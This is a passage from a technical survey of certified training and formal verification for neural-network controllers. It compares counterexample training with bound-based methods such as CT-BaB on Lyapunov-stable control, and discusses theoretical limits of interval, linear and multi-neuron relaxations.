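| Linear system | 99.9% | 99.99% | 99.9999% | 99.9999% |
| Linear system, harder layout | none | none | 99% | 99.9999% |
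| Pendulum | 80% | 90% | 99.9999% | 99.9999% |
| Collision avoidance | 80% | 99% | 99.9999% | 99.9999% |

The logarithm produced most of the gain, but the harder layout needed both improvements. With both, the average time at 99.9999% was between 42 and 175 seconds. On the pendulum at 80%, the two together reduced the average time from 721 seconds to 77.

Higher dimensions were still difficult. With three state variables, the full method verified a guarantee of 99.9999% on one task in about eight minutes. On the other task, it verified 99.99% but failed at 99.9999%. With four state variables, it verified 99.99% within 90 minutes, but only in five of ten runs. All these probabilities depend on the model of the noise, and even a small error in that model could invalidate a guarantee of 99.9999%.

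### Training on points and training on bounds

All these methods split boxes or cells to verify a network, but they compute the training loss at individual states. Wang, Knoedler and colleagues add the centres of unproved boxes to the training data. If a box remains unproved only because its bounds are loose, its centre may already satisfy the condition, and the loss does not penalise loose bounds. ART would instead compute the gradient of the bound on that box.

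Their loss also limits the margin. Wherever the second condition is the limiting one, the loss pulls q towards exactly 0.05 and penalises any higher value. The verifier can prove the condition there only once the bound gap falls below roughly 0.05, which helps explain why they allow such small boxes. A larger target would make verification easier, but they note that it would also shrink the safe set.

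The methods for noisy systems encourage weights that are easier to verify, because their loss at each training state includes the allowance τK or a similar one. Chatterjee and colleagues also add a penalty when τK exceeds a chosen limit. Reducing K tightens the check on every cell and permits a coarser grid. But this is less precise than training on bounds over individual pieces, because K is a single number for the whole state space. The penalty discourages steep slopes even where they cause no problem, although the certificate needs some slope to separate the starting states from the unsafe ones.

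Training the controller along with the certificate also helps. Žikelić and colleagues could not find certificates for three poorly trained controllers while keeping their weights fixed. When they trained the controller and certificate together, they verified 96.7% on the two-dimensional system and 80.9% on collision avoidance. Verification still failed on the pendulum, so the method needs a reasonable initial controller.

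Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, argue that training on counterexamples often leaves bounds too loose for efficient verification, and they train on bounds over pieces of the input region instead. The barrier and supermartingale experiments are consistent with this argument but do not test it, because none of them trains the same system both on counterexamples and on bounds over pieces.

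## Lyapunov-stable controllers

A barrier function can prove that a system stays safe, but not that it settles. A hovering drone, for example, must also return to its position after a gust of wind, which control engineers prove with a Lyapunov function. Researchers have trained controllers and Lyapunov functions for the same systems both on counterexamples and on bounds over pieces of the input region, so these controllers offer the most direct comparison of the two approaches.

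In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) trained controllers on counterexamples. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound* (Shi, Hsieh and Zhang, 2024) introduced CT-BaB, which trains on pieces of the input region. A revised version of the paper, with Li as a fourth author, appeared in June 2026. Both versions use the results of Yang, Dai and colleagues as the baseline.

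### The Lyapunov condition

An equilibrium is a state in which the system remains if nothing disturbs it. The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the controlled system returns to the equilibrium. A Lyapunov function V is zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else. If x′ is the state that follows x, the Lyapunov condition is

V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x),

where κ is a constant between 0 and 1. After t steps, V is at most (1 − κ)ᵗ times its starting value, so the system gets ever closer to the equilibrium.

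Real controllers have limited strength, so the condition usually fails far from the equilibrium. For example, the reactor is x degrees above its normal temperature and drifts 40% further away each minute. The controller corrects by 0.9x, but can heat or cool the reactor by at most 1 degree per minute. When x is below about 1.1, each step halves it. Above that, the next value is 1.4x − 1. At 2.5 degrees, the drift equals the strongest possible cooling, so the region of attraction runs from −2.5 to 2.5.

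With V = x² and κ = 0.1, the condition holds only up to about 2.2 degrees. At 2.3 degrees the reactor still recovers, but V falls by 7% in the next step instead of the required 10%. A certified region is therefore usually smaller than the true region of attraction.

### One violation function for the whole box

Yang and colleagues choose a box of states and certify the region inside it where V is below a threshold ρ. From every state in this region, V must fall as required and the next state must stay in the box. The next state then also has V below ρ, so it is in the region too, and the system can never leave.

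A verifier needs a property over a box, but the certified region has a curved boundary that changes whenever V changes. Both teams therefore use a violation function that covers the whole box:

g(x) = min{ρ − V(x), D(x) + E(x)}

Here D(x) is the amount by which V(x′) exceeds (1 − κ)V(x), or zero if it does not. E(x) is the distance by which x′ lies outside the box, summed over the state variables. The property is g(x) ≤ 0 for every x in the box.

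For the reactor, with a box from −4 to 4, three states give these values:

| ρ | x | V(x) | V(x′) | g(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.8 | 3.24 | 2.31 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 9 | 10.24 | −5 |
| 9 | 2.8 | 7.84 | 8.53 | 1.16 |

In the second row, V rises, but the state passes because it lies outside the certified region. In the third row, the higher threshold puts the state inside the region, so the rise in V is a violation.

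The property is thus that if V is below ρ, V must fall and the next state must stay in the box. Earlier methods required V to fall everywhere in the box and then certified the largest region with V below some threshold that fitted inside the box. Yang and colleagues give an example where this leaves out many states that do converge. In a two-dimensional system where each step shrinks the state by 10%, every state in a square box converges to the centre, and their method certifies the whole square. With V equal to the squared distance from the centre, the older method certifies only the largest circle that fits, which covers 79% of the square. On their harder systems, the older requirement was impossible to meet, and a gradient attack always found violations somewhere in the box.

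But training can also easily satisfy the implication in a useless way, by shrinking the region where it applies. If training multiplies the reactor's V by 1,000 and leaves ρ at 4, the certified region shrinks to 0.06 degrees on either side of normal. Almost every state in the box then lies outside the region and passes whatever the controller does. Any training method for this property therefore needs a separate term that keeps the region large.

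### Training on counterexamples

Yang and colleagues construct V to be zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere. V is either a quadratic function or a small neural network plus a weighted sum of distances from the equilibrium. This leaves only the decrease of V and the limits of the box to prove.

Training alternates between two steps. A gradient attack searches the box for states with a large violation and adds them to a data set. Gradient descent then changes the controller and V to reduce the violations on that data set. To enlarge the region, the training loss also penalises values of V above ρ at chosen states that the region should contain. A further penalty on large weights makes the functions less steep and indirectly easier to verify. The box starts small and gradually grows.

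Earlier methods of this type used a computationally intensive constraint solver to find counterexamples during training. Yang and colleagues replaced the solver with the gradient attack and ran the verifier α,β-CROWN only after training. They then used bisection to find the largest ρ for which verification succeeded.

The hardest of these systems use output feedback, where the controller sees sensor readings instead of the full state. A second network, the observer, estimates the state from those readings. The proof has to cover every combination of true state and estimation error in the box, which doubles the number of input dimensions. For example, a quadrotor with a lidar sensor has four state variables in this setting, so the proof covers eight input dimensions.

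Verification took 33 seconds for a pendulum with two state variables, 1.1 hours for a quadrotor with six and 8.9 hours for a quadrotor with eight. The controllers had only eight neurons in each hidden layer, so network size does not explain these times. Because training used only individual states, the loss accounted for the looseness of the bounds only indirectly, through a penalty on large weights.

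### How CT-BaB trains on pieces

CT-BaB computes upper bounds on g over boxes and trains on those bounds. Shi and colleagues describe the following procedure in the 2024 version.

1. Divide the box into a regular grid of about 40,000 to 58,000 pieces, which make up the initial training set.
2. For each piece in a batch of 30,000, compute an upper bound ḡ on the violation. CROWN's linear bounds do most of the work, but the ranges of the hidden neurons come from plain interval bounds, which are cheaper and may be easier to optimise.
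3. Run a short gradient attack on each piece to find an actual state with a large violation.
4. Update the controller and V to reduce the loss.
5. Bisect every piece in the batch that still has ḡ > 0, and put both halves into the training set.
6. After training, give the network to α,β-CROWN for a complete proof.

Splitting begins after 100 training steps, so the network does not start with an enormous number of pieces created by its random initial weights.

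The loss has three terms. The first is the average of max(ḡ + 0.01, 0) over the pieces. The second adds 0.01 to the largest violation found by the attack and multiplies the result by 0.0001. This term helps remove real violations quickly and remains useful where the bounds are too loose to prove anything. The third term keeps the region large. If fewer than a chosen share of randomly sampled states have V below ρ, it pushes V down at the other samples.

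The 0.01 is meant to create a margin, but in the paper's formula it does not do so inside the region. There, ρ − V is positive and D + E is never negative, so g cannot fall below zero. As in ART, the loss is flat once the condition holds, so making V fall faster than required does not reduce it.

For step 5, CT-BaB tries a cut along every dimension, computes the loss on both halves, and keeps the cut with the lowest total. With six dimensions, this requires bounding 12 smaller boxes for each piece, which a graphics processor can do in parallel. ART instead predicts the best cut from a gradient. This takes less computation than measuring the effect of each cut directly, but it led to a poor second cut in the radar example.

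Training could also appear to improve the controller by sending the system out of the box to a state where V is small, which lowers the computed rise in V. When computing bounds, CT-BaB therefore treats V as above ρ at any next state outside the box.

Unlike ART, CT-BaB can stop training before the loss is zero on every piece and leave the remaining pieces to the verifier, which can split them much further once the weights are fixed.

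### Comparison with counterexample training

Both methods used the same network architectures. The two-dimensional systems are a pendulum that a motor holds upright and a vehicle that follows a path. Each has an easy version with a strong actuator and a harder one with a weak actuator. In the easy pendulum task, the motor is about eight times as strong as the greatest pull of gravity. The six-dimensional system is a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane.

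The next table gives the 2024 results. Shi and colleagues report the size of each certified region, and each percentage is that size divided by the size of the box.

| System | Counterexamples: verification | Counterexamples: share of box | CT-BaB: verification | CT-BaB: share of box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 33 s | 42% | 32 s | 86% |
| Pendulum, weak motor | 25 s | 33% | 26 s | 48% |
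| Path tracking, strong steering | 39 s | 51% | 31 s | 60% |
| Path tracking, weak steering | 34 s | 29% | 27 s | 32% |
| Quadrotor | 1.1 h | 0.1% | 11.5 min | 2% |

The quadrotor percentages are calculated assuming that the box allows a tilt of up to π/2 in either direction, as in Yang and colleagues' paper. If the limit were π, the percentages would be half as large.

CT-BaB certified a larger region on every system. The verification times for the first four systems are not very informative, because most of that time is spent starting the verifier. On the quadrotor, verification was more than five times faster even though the region was 16 times larger.

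CT-BaB took 6 to 32 minutes to train on the two-dimensional systems and 107 minutes on the quadrotor. Its training and verification together took about two hours on the quadrotor, so it saves time overall there only if the baseline took more than about 50 minutes to train. CT-BaB moves some of the work from verification into training, which is worthwhile if engineers need to verify a network repeatedly, or if the alternative is a network they cannot verify at all.

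The comparison does not isolate the effect of training on bounds. CT-BaB also starts from random weights, whereas Yang and colleagues start from a classical linear controller and use it to choose the states the region should contain. The two methods encourage large regions in different ways, which could account for some of the difference in size. Training CT-BaB only on the attack's counterexamples, with its other features unchanged, would show how much the bounds contribute.

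### Where the pieces go

The number of pieces varied enormously between systems, even between those with two dimensions:

| System | Pieces at the start | Pieces at the end | Proved at the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 58,080 | 68,686 | 100% |
| Pendulum, weak motor | 58,080 | 657,043 | 100% |
| Path tracking, strong steering | 40,400 | 7,586,381 | 94.95% |
| Path tracking, weak steering | 40,400 | 222,831 | 99.97% |
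| Quadrotor | 46,336 | 34,092,930 | 88.18% |

The number of dimensions does not determine the number of pieces on its own. Each bisection adds one piece, so the easiest pendulum needed only about 10,600 bisections after the initial grid. Path tracking with strong steering has the same number of dimensions but needed 7.5 million. It also ended with 34 times as many pieces as the version with weak steering, which should be the harder control problem. The larger certified region with strong steering may explain part of this difference, since pieces outside the region pass easily, and the training settings also differed.

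If the splitting were even, the quadrotor's 34 million pieces would correspond to about 25 levels of bisection, or roughly four bisections per dimension. Each piece would then be about one sixteenth as wide as the box in each dimension. Even this many pieces gives only modest resolution in six dimensions, so the placement of the small pieces matters a great deal.

The 2024 version tested this on the quadrotor by changing the splitting rule. One variant started with a fine grid and never split it further. Another split regions during training but always cut the longest edge.

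| Splitting | Pieces at the end | Proved, all pieces | Proved, pieces possibly in the region | Region size | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best cut by loss | 34.1 million | 88.18% | 86.95% | 54.39 | yes |
| Longest edge | 20.5 million | 90.05% | 55.62% | 0.0095 | no |
| Fixed fine grid | 64.9 million | 99.95% | 38.29% | 0.08 | no |

The fixed grid has the highest share of proved pieces but one of the worst controllers. The high share is misleading because the property is an implication that holds wherever V is above ρ, regardless of what the controller does, and almost all of the pieces lie there. The region where V is below ρ shrank to less than 1/600 of the size CT-BaB achieved, and most of the pieces that might overlap it remained unproved. When Shi and colleagues increased the weight of the region-size term, training failed to converge and the attack found many counterexamples.

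The ratio of the two percentages in each row gives the share of pieces that might lie in the region, because every unproved piece is one of them. With the fixed grid, the unproved pieces are 0.05% of the total and 61.71% of those that might lie in the region, so only about 50,000 of the 64.9 million pieces, or 0.08%, might be in the part of the box where the controller matters. For longest-edge splitting, the share is about 22%. For CT-BaB's own rule, it is about 91%, although the region fills only 2% of the box.

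This result is the clearest evidence in the CT-BaB papers for splitting during training, since the fixed grid failed even with nearly twice as many pieces. It also suggests that the choice of cut can determine whether training succeeds, whereas in ordinary verification a poor choice mainly slows the process. If the bounds near the equilibrium stay loose, shrinking the region is the easiest way to reduce the loss, so training may do little to improve the controller.

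### Giving the pieces to the verifier

In the 2024 version, the verifier started from the whole box and had to repeat the search for parts that needed fine splitting. In the 2026 version, Shi and colleagues export the pieces from training and start the verifier from them. This does not weaken the proof as long as the pieces cover the box, because the verifier computes new bounds on every piece with the final weights.

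On the eight-dimensional quadrotor with output feedback, verification was more than 11 times faster than for the baseline trained on counterexamples, and the certified region was 164 times larger.

Tighter bounds and reused splits could both have contributed to this saving. Training on counterexamples produces no splits to reuse, so part of CT-BaB's advantage may come from its list of pieces rather than the network's weights.

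For the six-dimensional quadrotor of 2024, the bounds had already proved 88% of the 34 million pieces by the end of training. A verifier that started from those pieces would have had only about 4 million left to split.

### States near the equilibrium

The Lyapunov condition has no margin at the equilibrium, where V is zero both before and after the step, so the condition is hardest to prove on small pieces around it. For the reactor, interval bounds on a piece from 0 to w give V(x′) at most 0.25w² and V(x) at least 0, so the computed violation is 0.25w². This is positive however small w is, even though V falls at every state in the piece except the equilibrium.

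The shape of V and the position of the cuts both affect whether the proof succeeds. If we replace x² with |x|, linear bounds on the piece from 0 to w are exact for V(x′) = 0.5x and V(x) = x, so the computed change, 0.5x − 0.9x = −0.4x, is never positive and the proof succeeds. On a piece from −w to w, the bend at zero makes the bounds loose and the proof fails. Cutting exactly at the equilibrium can therefore help when V is made of straight segments. With a quadratic V, linear bounds on the piece from 0 to w still leave a small positive violation.

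Yang and colleagues changed the verifier's splitting rule to favour cuts at the equilibrium. This suits their neural Lyapunov functions well, but they used quadratic Lyapunov functions for the quadrotor and do not describe a further step that would verify the remaining subregions for that system.

Li and colleagues allow a small tolerance instead. The code in their tutorial accepts V(x′) ≤ 0.9V(x) + 0.000001. Applied repeatedly, this inequality implies that V eventually falls to about 0.00001 or less, so the system provably reaches a tiny neighbourhood of the equilibrium but may not converge to the exact point. This difference is unimportant for most machines, but it matters if κ is very small, because the bound on V is the tolerance divided by κ, which is 0.1 here.

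A third option is to prove the property everywhere except in a small box around the equilibrium. A separate argument, such as one based on a linear approximation of the system, must then cover the box. The 2024 CT-BaB paper does not mention leaving anything out, but its initial numbers of pieces, 58,080 and 40,400, equal 241² − 1 and 201² − 1. These are the numbers of cells in a 241 × 241 grid and a 201 × 201 grid with the central cell removed. The match suggests that the software leaves out a central box, but does not establish it.

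It is also easy to make a mistake when leaving states out. DITL, an earlier method for training Lyapunov controllers, was supposed to skip states where all six variables of an aircraft model were within 0.1 of zero, in a box from −1 to 1. Yang and colleagues found that its code skipped every state where any one variable was that close to zero. The intended check would have covered all but a millionth of the box, but the actual check covered only 0.9⁶, or 53%. After DITL's developers corrected the error, training no longer succeeded on this system. The original proof was invalid because the pieces did not cover the region, not because the bounds were wrong.

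On most of the systems, CT-BaB also concentrates its small pieces where at least one state variable is close to its equilibrium value. V is small at these states, so even a slight looseness in the bounds can exceed the required decrease.

A further weakness is that the 2024 quadrotor experiments set κ to zero, although both papers' definition of convergence requires it to be positive. The condition then requires only that V not rise, so a quadrotor that circled the equilibrium forever at a constant value of V would satisfy it. The proof shows that the quadrotor stays inside the certified region, but the inequality alone does not show that it settles into a hover. The verifier may have found a strict decrease on most pieces, and simulations by Yang and colleagues did show V falling for their own controller. Verifying the condition with a small positive κ would guarantee convergence directly.

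### How much of the box is certified

In the 2024 results, CT-BaB's certified region covers 86% of the box for the easiest pendulum but only 2% for the quadrotor. This gap may not reflect the effect of dimension on what the method can prove.

But much of the decline is ordinary geometry. A quadratic V gives an elliptical region, and even the largest ellipse or ellipsoid aligned with the sides of a box fills less of it as the number of dimensions grows:

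| Dimensions | Largest share of the box |
|---|---|
| 2 | 79% |
| 4 | 31% |
| 6 | 8% |
| 8 | 1.6% |

A quadrotor region that covers 2% of the box has the same volume as the largest ellipsoid that fits in the box, shrunk to about 79% of its width in every direction. The largest eight-dimensional ellipsoid, shrunk by the same proportion, would cover only about 0.25% of its box, an eighth of the quadrotor region's share. The improvements are also smaller when measured by width, though still substantial. A 16-fold increase in six-dimensional volume makes a region about 1.6 times as wide, and a 164-fold increase in eight dimensions makes it about 1.9 times as wide.

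The systems differ in more than dimension. The pendulum's motor can overpower gravity, the researchers chose each box by hand, and the quadrotor uses a quadratic V where the pendulum uses a neural network. The training target for the region's size also varied. For the quadrotor in 2024, Shi and colleagues aimed for 10% of sampled states to lie inside the region, but far fewer did. They then lowered ρ from 1 to 0.9 to make verification easier. For a quadratic V in six dimensions, that reduces the region's volume by about 27% if the region does not touch the sides of the box.

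Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they have tested only low-dimensional systems and that splitting inputs becomes less efficient as the number of dimensions grows. They suggest splitting on neurons instead. But this would not address the looseness in the bounds that comes from the system's own equations, and because these controllers have so few neurons, the equations and V probably cause much of that looseness.

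*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) addresses this difficulty by splitting the controller's neurons and refining the bounds on the system's equations in the same search. The method verifies that a finished controller reaches a target and avoids unsafe states within a fixed number of steps. It does not train the controller or prove convergence over unlimited time.

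## Functions that interval bounds cannot certify

A network with one input x and two identical hidden neurons can compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), which is always 0. For x between 0 and 1, interval bounds put each neuron in [0, 1] and the difference in [−1, 1]. Splitting the input range into n equal pieces narrows the bounds on the difference to [−1/n, 1/n]. With 101 pieces, a verifier can prove that the output stays below 0.01, but it cannot prove that the output is exactly 0, however many pieces it uses. A verifier using linear bounds can prove this without splitting, because both ReLUs output x on this range and the two copies cancel.

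If x can also be negative, linear bounds are no longer exact. For x between −1 and 1, the upper line of one ReLU is 0.5x + 0.5 and the lower line of the other is αx. Even the best α gives only [−0.5, 0.5]. Splitting the range at x = 0 makes the bounds exact again. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, use this network to illustrate multi-neuron bounds, which describe several neurons jointly. Such a bound can include the constraint that the two neurons are always equal, so it gives exactly 0 on the whole range.

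The bounds here are loose because of the network, not the function it computes. A network whose weights are all zero also outputs 0, and interval bounds are exact on it. Certified training can choose the weights, so its success depends on whether every useful function has some network with tight bounds and whether gradient descent can find that network.

### Networks with nearly exact interval bounds

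*Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) proved that such networks exist. It starts with two networks that compute the same function, which falls from 1 to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Interval bounds give an output range of [0, 1.5] for one network and the exact range, [0, 1], for the other.

Their theorem guarantees that for any continuous function f on a closed and bounded region and any error δ > 0, there is a ReLU network whose interval bounds approximate the range of f on every box in the region. If the values of f on a box B run from l to u, the interval bounds on B contain [l + δ, u − δ] and lie inside [l − δ, u + δ].

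The same network works for every box, from a single point to the largest box in the region, so the theorem applies beyond small balls around data. In principle, the theorem makes splitting unnecessary. For example, if a continuous function F satisfies a property with a margin of 0.2, then with δ = 0.1 there is a network for which a single interval computation on the whole box gives a lower bound of at least 0.1, which proves the property.

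The proof cuts the range of f into horizontal slices of height δ/2. For each slice, a small network outputs 1 where f is well above the slice and 0 where f is well below it. The sum of these outputs, multiplied by δ/2, approximates f. Each slice network adds up bumps and clips the sum at 1. A bump equals 1 on one box of a grid and falls to 0 before the next grid points.

Clipping keeps the intervals tight. The sum of overlapping bumps can have a very loose interval, but if one bump is certainly 1 on B, the sum is at least 1 and clipping makes it exactly 1. Only four slices can then add to the error, two near the lowest value of f on B and two near the highest.

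These networks can be enormous. Suppose f has five inputs, its inputs and values all lie between 0 and 1, and its value never changes by more than the largest change in any input. For δ = 0.2, the construction needs ten slices and a grid with ten intervals along each input. That grid contains 55⁵ boxes, or about 500 million, and the construction can place a bump on each of them in every slice. Many of these bumps would be redundant. For comparison, an ACAS Xu network, which also has five inputs, has only 300 ReLUs.

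Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020), in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, extended the theorem to most activation functions in use, including the sigmoid and tanh. They also showed, assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory, that no fast procedure can turn every network into a nearly equivalent one with nearly exact interval bounds. With such a procedure, we could find the approximate range of any network by running one interval computation on its replacement. But for networks with outputs between 0 and 1, finding the range to within any fixed error below 1/2 is harder than an NP-complete problem. The same argument applies to every abstract domain that is quick to compute.

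This hardness result concerns worst-case networks and a procedure that must preserve a given function. Training can produce a different function that is easier to bound, so the result doesn't rule out success on a particular task. But Baader, Mirman and Vechev say that their existence theorem provides no training method, and that when a search fails, either the network was too small or the optimiser failed. The 19 properties left unproved in the car collision test could have either cause.

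### Three points on a line

*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proves an impossibility result that seems to contradict the existence theorem. It uses only three data points, with negative labels at x = −2 and x = 2 and a positive label at x = 0. The network's output must have the correct sign on the interval of radius ε around each point, for every ε < 1. Neighboring points are 2 apart, so the intervals almost touch when ε is close to 1. Interval bounds cannot prove all these requirements for any single ReLU network, whatever its size or architecture.

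Interval bounds can fail to certify a true property even for a very simple network, such as f(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals 1 − |x|. On the interval from −ε to ε, each ReLU lies in [0, ε], so the interval lower bound is 1 − 2ε, while the true minimum is 1 − ε. The bounds therefore prove a positive output only for ε below 0.5, although the output is positive for every ε below 1.

Other networks can do better than 0.5, but none can cover every ε below 1. The output changes sign at x = −1 and x = 1, so by continuity it must be 0 at both. Mirman and colleagues prove that if a network gives the same output at two inputs, the interval bounds for some interval strictly between them include that output. The bounds for some interval inside (−1, 1) therefore include 0, so they cannot prove that the output is positive there.

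The proof goes through the network one operation at a time, and addition is the clearest example. Suppose two neurons have values 0 and 1 at one input and 1 and 0 at another, so their sum is 1 both times. Intervals treat the neurons as independent, so they also allow both to be 0.5, the middle of each range, which gives the same sum.

The two theorems are compatible because the existence theorem requires a margin. For a fixed ε, such as 0.9, the function 1 − |x| has a margin of 0.1 on the middle interval, so there is a network whose output interval bounds can prove positive there. No single network works for every ε below 1, because the margin shrinks to zero as ε approaches 1. The margin in the Lyapunov condition also shrinks to zero at the equilibrium.

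Splitting the region around the middle point once, at 0, removes this impossibility. On the half from 0 to ε, ReLU(−x) is 0, so intervals give exactly [1 − ε, 1], and the left half gives the same result. Intervals can then prove every requirement for 1 − |x|, which they cannot do for any network without the split. The theorem therefore limits certified training only when regions are not split. Linear bounds don't need the split in this example, because their upper bounds on ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), (x + ε)/2 and (−x + ε)/2, add up to exactly ε.

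Mirman and colleagues offer their result as an explanation for the poor accuracy of certified networks, but the size of the networks and the difficulty of training them are more likely causes. In 2021, the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, was about 60%, while ordinary networks classified over 95% correctly. Those experiments used a fixed radius, and as long as the closed balls of that radius around images of different classes don't touch, the existence theorem guarantees a network that intervals can certify on all of them.

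They also prove a stronger result for networks with one hidden layer, which holds even when the radius is fixed. Place points at 2, 4, 6 and so on, with labels that alternate between −1 and 1. The network must output exactly the label at each point, and interval bounds must prove the correct sign within a radius α of each point, where α is at most 1. No network with one hidden layer can do this for ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points, where the brackets mean rounding up. With α = 0.02, 105 points are too many, although the intervals around them cover only about 2% of the stretch of line they span.

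The proof uses the fact that a ReLU stays active once x has passed its bend. To make the function turn back, a one-layer network must therefore add neurons whose slopes cancel the earlier ones. The slopes cancel in the real output, but interval arithmetic adds their sizes, so the bounds become looser with every turn. A second hidden layer can clip the result, as it does in the bumps. For one-layer networks, the boxes around the points must shrink roughly in proportion to the number of turns.

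### Exact bounds for the maximum of two inputs

Linear bounds also have limits. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) reports that tighter bounds enlarge the class of one-input functions that some network can express with exact bounds, and can allow exponentially more networks for the same function. But with several inputs, even the most precise method of bounding each ReLU separately cannot give exact bounds for any network that expresses certain simple functions, such as the maximum of two numbers.

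The network x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) computes this maximum. When both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the true largest output is 1, and the bounds compare as follows:

| Method | Computed largest output |
|---|---|
| Intervals | 2 |
| Linear bounds | 1.5 |
| Linear bounds on four equal squares | 1.25 |
| Linear bounds, split by whether x₁ ≥ x₂ | 1 |
| Multi-neuron bounds | 1 |

The ReLU bends along the diagonal x₁ = x₂, but the sides of a box are parallel to the axes. However small the boxes are, one of them contains the corner (1, 1) and crosses the bend. With square boxes of width w, the bound is 1 + w/2. Boxes narrower than 0.2 are therefore enough to prove that the maximum is below 1.1, but no positive width proves that it is at most 1. A single split on the sign of the ReLU's input does prove this, because it divides the region along the diagonal.

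The impossibility must refer to exact bounds on every box within the domain, because it is easy to make the bounds exact on one chosen box. Let y be the output of the network above, and add a layer that computes 1 − ReLU(1 − y). This layer leaves y unchanged when y is at most 1, so the new network still computes the maximum on the unit square. The interval bounds on y there are [0, 2], and the extra layer clips them to the exact range, [0, 1]. On the smaller square where both inputs lie between 0 and 0.5, the interval bounds are still [0, 1], although the true range is [0, 0.5].

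This is encouraging for training on a single property, because the bounds only have to be tight enough on one region. A network that limits its output there can be certified even if its bounds are loose elsewhere. A method that splits the region needs bounds on each piece that are tight enough to fit within the margin, but no tighter.

The limit on bounding ReLUs separately first appeared in experiments. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, tested whether verifiers that replace each ReLU with linear constraints failed because they solved the resulting problem only approximately. They used more than 22 years of processor time to solve it exactly on the MNIST and CIFAR image sets. This did not significantly narrow the gap between what verifiers could prove and what attacks could refute, which showed that the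 constraints themselves were too loose. The experiments concerned small balls around images, but the same looseness appears on the unit square above.

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) describes a way around this without treating several ReLUs jointly. The barrier applies to methods that constrain a ReLU's output using only its incoming value, such as x₁ − x₂. Using the individual inputs as well can give tighter bounds. In the maximum example, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) cannot exceed 1 − x₂, and adding x₂ to both sides gives the exact bound of 1. In experiments, a fast algorithm based on such constraints outperformed the best possible method restricted by the barrier.

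### Bounding whole layers together

Mao and colleagues asked whether multi-neuron bounds could remove the problem completely. They studied the most precise layer-by-layer method, which encloses the possible values of a whole layer in the smallest convex set (a set that contains the straight line between any two of its points). They proved that for every convex polytope of inputs (a convex shape with flat sides) containing more than one point, and every number T, there is a ReLU network for which even this method computes a minimum at least T below the true minimum.

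In their construction, the first layer computes u₁ = ReLU(x + 1) and u₂ = ReLU(x) for x between −1 and 1. As x increases, the point (u₁, u₂) moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then turns towards (2, 1). The remaining layers compute 2|u₁ − 1| + 2|u₂ − 0.5|, which is at least 1 everywhere on this path. But a convex set that contains both ends of the path also contains their midpoint, (1, 0.5), where the output is 0. No input x produces this point, but the bounds for the later layers are computed over the whole convex set, so the computed minimum is at most 0. Multiplying the output by a large constant makes the error as large as desired.

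Processing several layers jointly doesn't solve the problem in general. Mao and colleagues proved the same result for methods that process any fixed share of the layers below 100% at a time. They insert layers that pass their values on unchanged, until the two important parts of the network are too far apart for the method to process together. They also checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments.

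Splitting the input region solves this problem. In the example, a cut at x = 0 separates the bent path into two straight ones, which are convex, so the computed minimum becomes exact. By the general theorem, if the pieces are convex polytopes that stay convex after every layer, the layer-by-layer bounds are exact on each piece, and combining them gives the exact range of the network. Such a partition always exists, because cutting wherever a neuron changes sign makes the network linear on each piece.

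These pieces can have slanted sides, unlike the boxes that ART and CT-BaB use. The theorem therefore describes splitting on neurons more closely than splitting on inputs. Exact bounds may be impossible with boxes, as the maximum example shows, but certifying a property that holds with a positive margin doesn't require them.

Mao and colleagues also compared how many pieces the two kinds of bound need in the worst case. They assume that a verifier that bounds each ReLU separately must keep splitting a piece until every neuron's sign is fixed, since its bounds are not guaranteed to be exact before that. A verifier that bounds whole layers can sometimes stop earlier and never needs more pieces. For a network that computes the maximum of d inputs, it needs one piece, while bounding each ReLU separately takes 2ᵈ⁻¹, or 512 for ten inputs.

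The paper's introduction says the number of pieces is strictly lower, but the general theorem proves only that it is never higher. The comparison also counts the pieces needed for exact bounds, whereas a verifier can stop splitting much sooner if the property holds with some margin. Each piece also takes more computation with whole-layer bounds, so the theorem doesn't show which approach is faster on a real network.

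Mao and colleagues also prove that every ReLU network has an equivalent network on which whole-layer bounds are exact for a given region. Their proof adds layers that clip the output to its true range, so it requires knowing that range in advance. They contrast this with the impossibility result for ReLUs bounded separately, but the contrast disappears when the region is fixed, because the clipping layer in the maximum example makes plain interval bounds exact too.

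A compromise is to use multi-neuron bounds only where they help most. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) compute joint bounds for a small set of neurons and keep separate bounds, which take less computation, for the rest. They select the neurons by the rules that verifiers normally use to decide which neuron to split, which identify neurons whose separate bounds are too loose. Adding the method to the verifier Marabou let it solve 49% more problems and reduced its running time by 17%.

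Their experiments checked trained networks on small balls around MNIST digits. The method is also sound on larger regions, but its benefit there is uncertain. More neurons are undecided on a large region, so a small selection covers a smaller share of them. As the region is split into smaller pieces, fewer neurons remain undecided, and separate bounds tighten even without the method.

### Why tighter bounds can train worse

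Tighter bounds can only help when proving a property of a finished network, but they can be a disadvantage in training. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same small network on MNIST with five kinds of bound, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.3, and then measured how many images they could certify. They computed the tightness score by applying each bound to an ordinarily trained network, with higher scores for tighter bounds.

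| Bounds used in training | Tightness | Images certified after training |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| Symbolic intervals, as in ReluVal | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN, with intervals for the hidden neurons | 2.15 | 75.4% |
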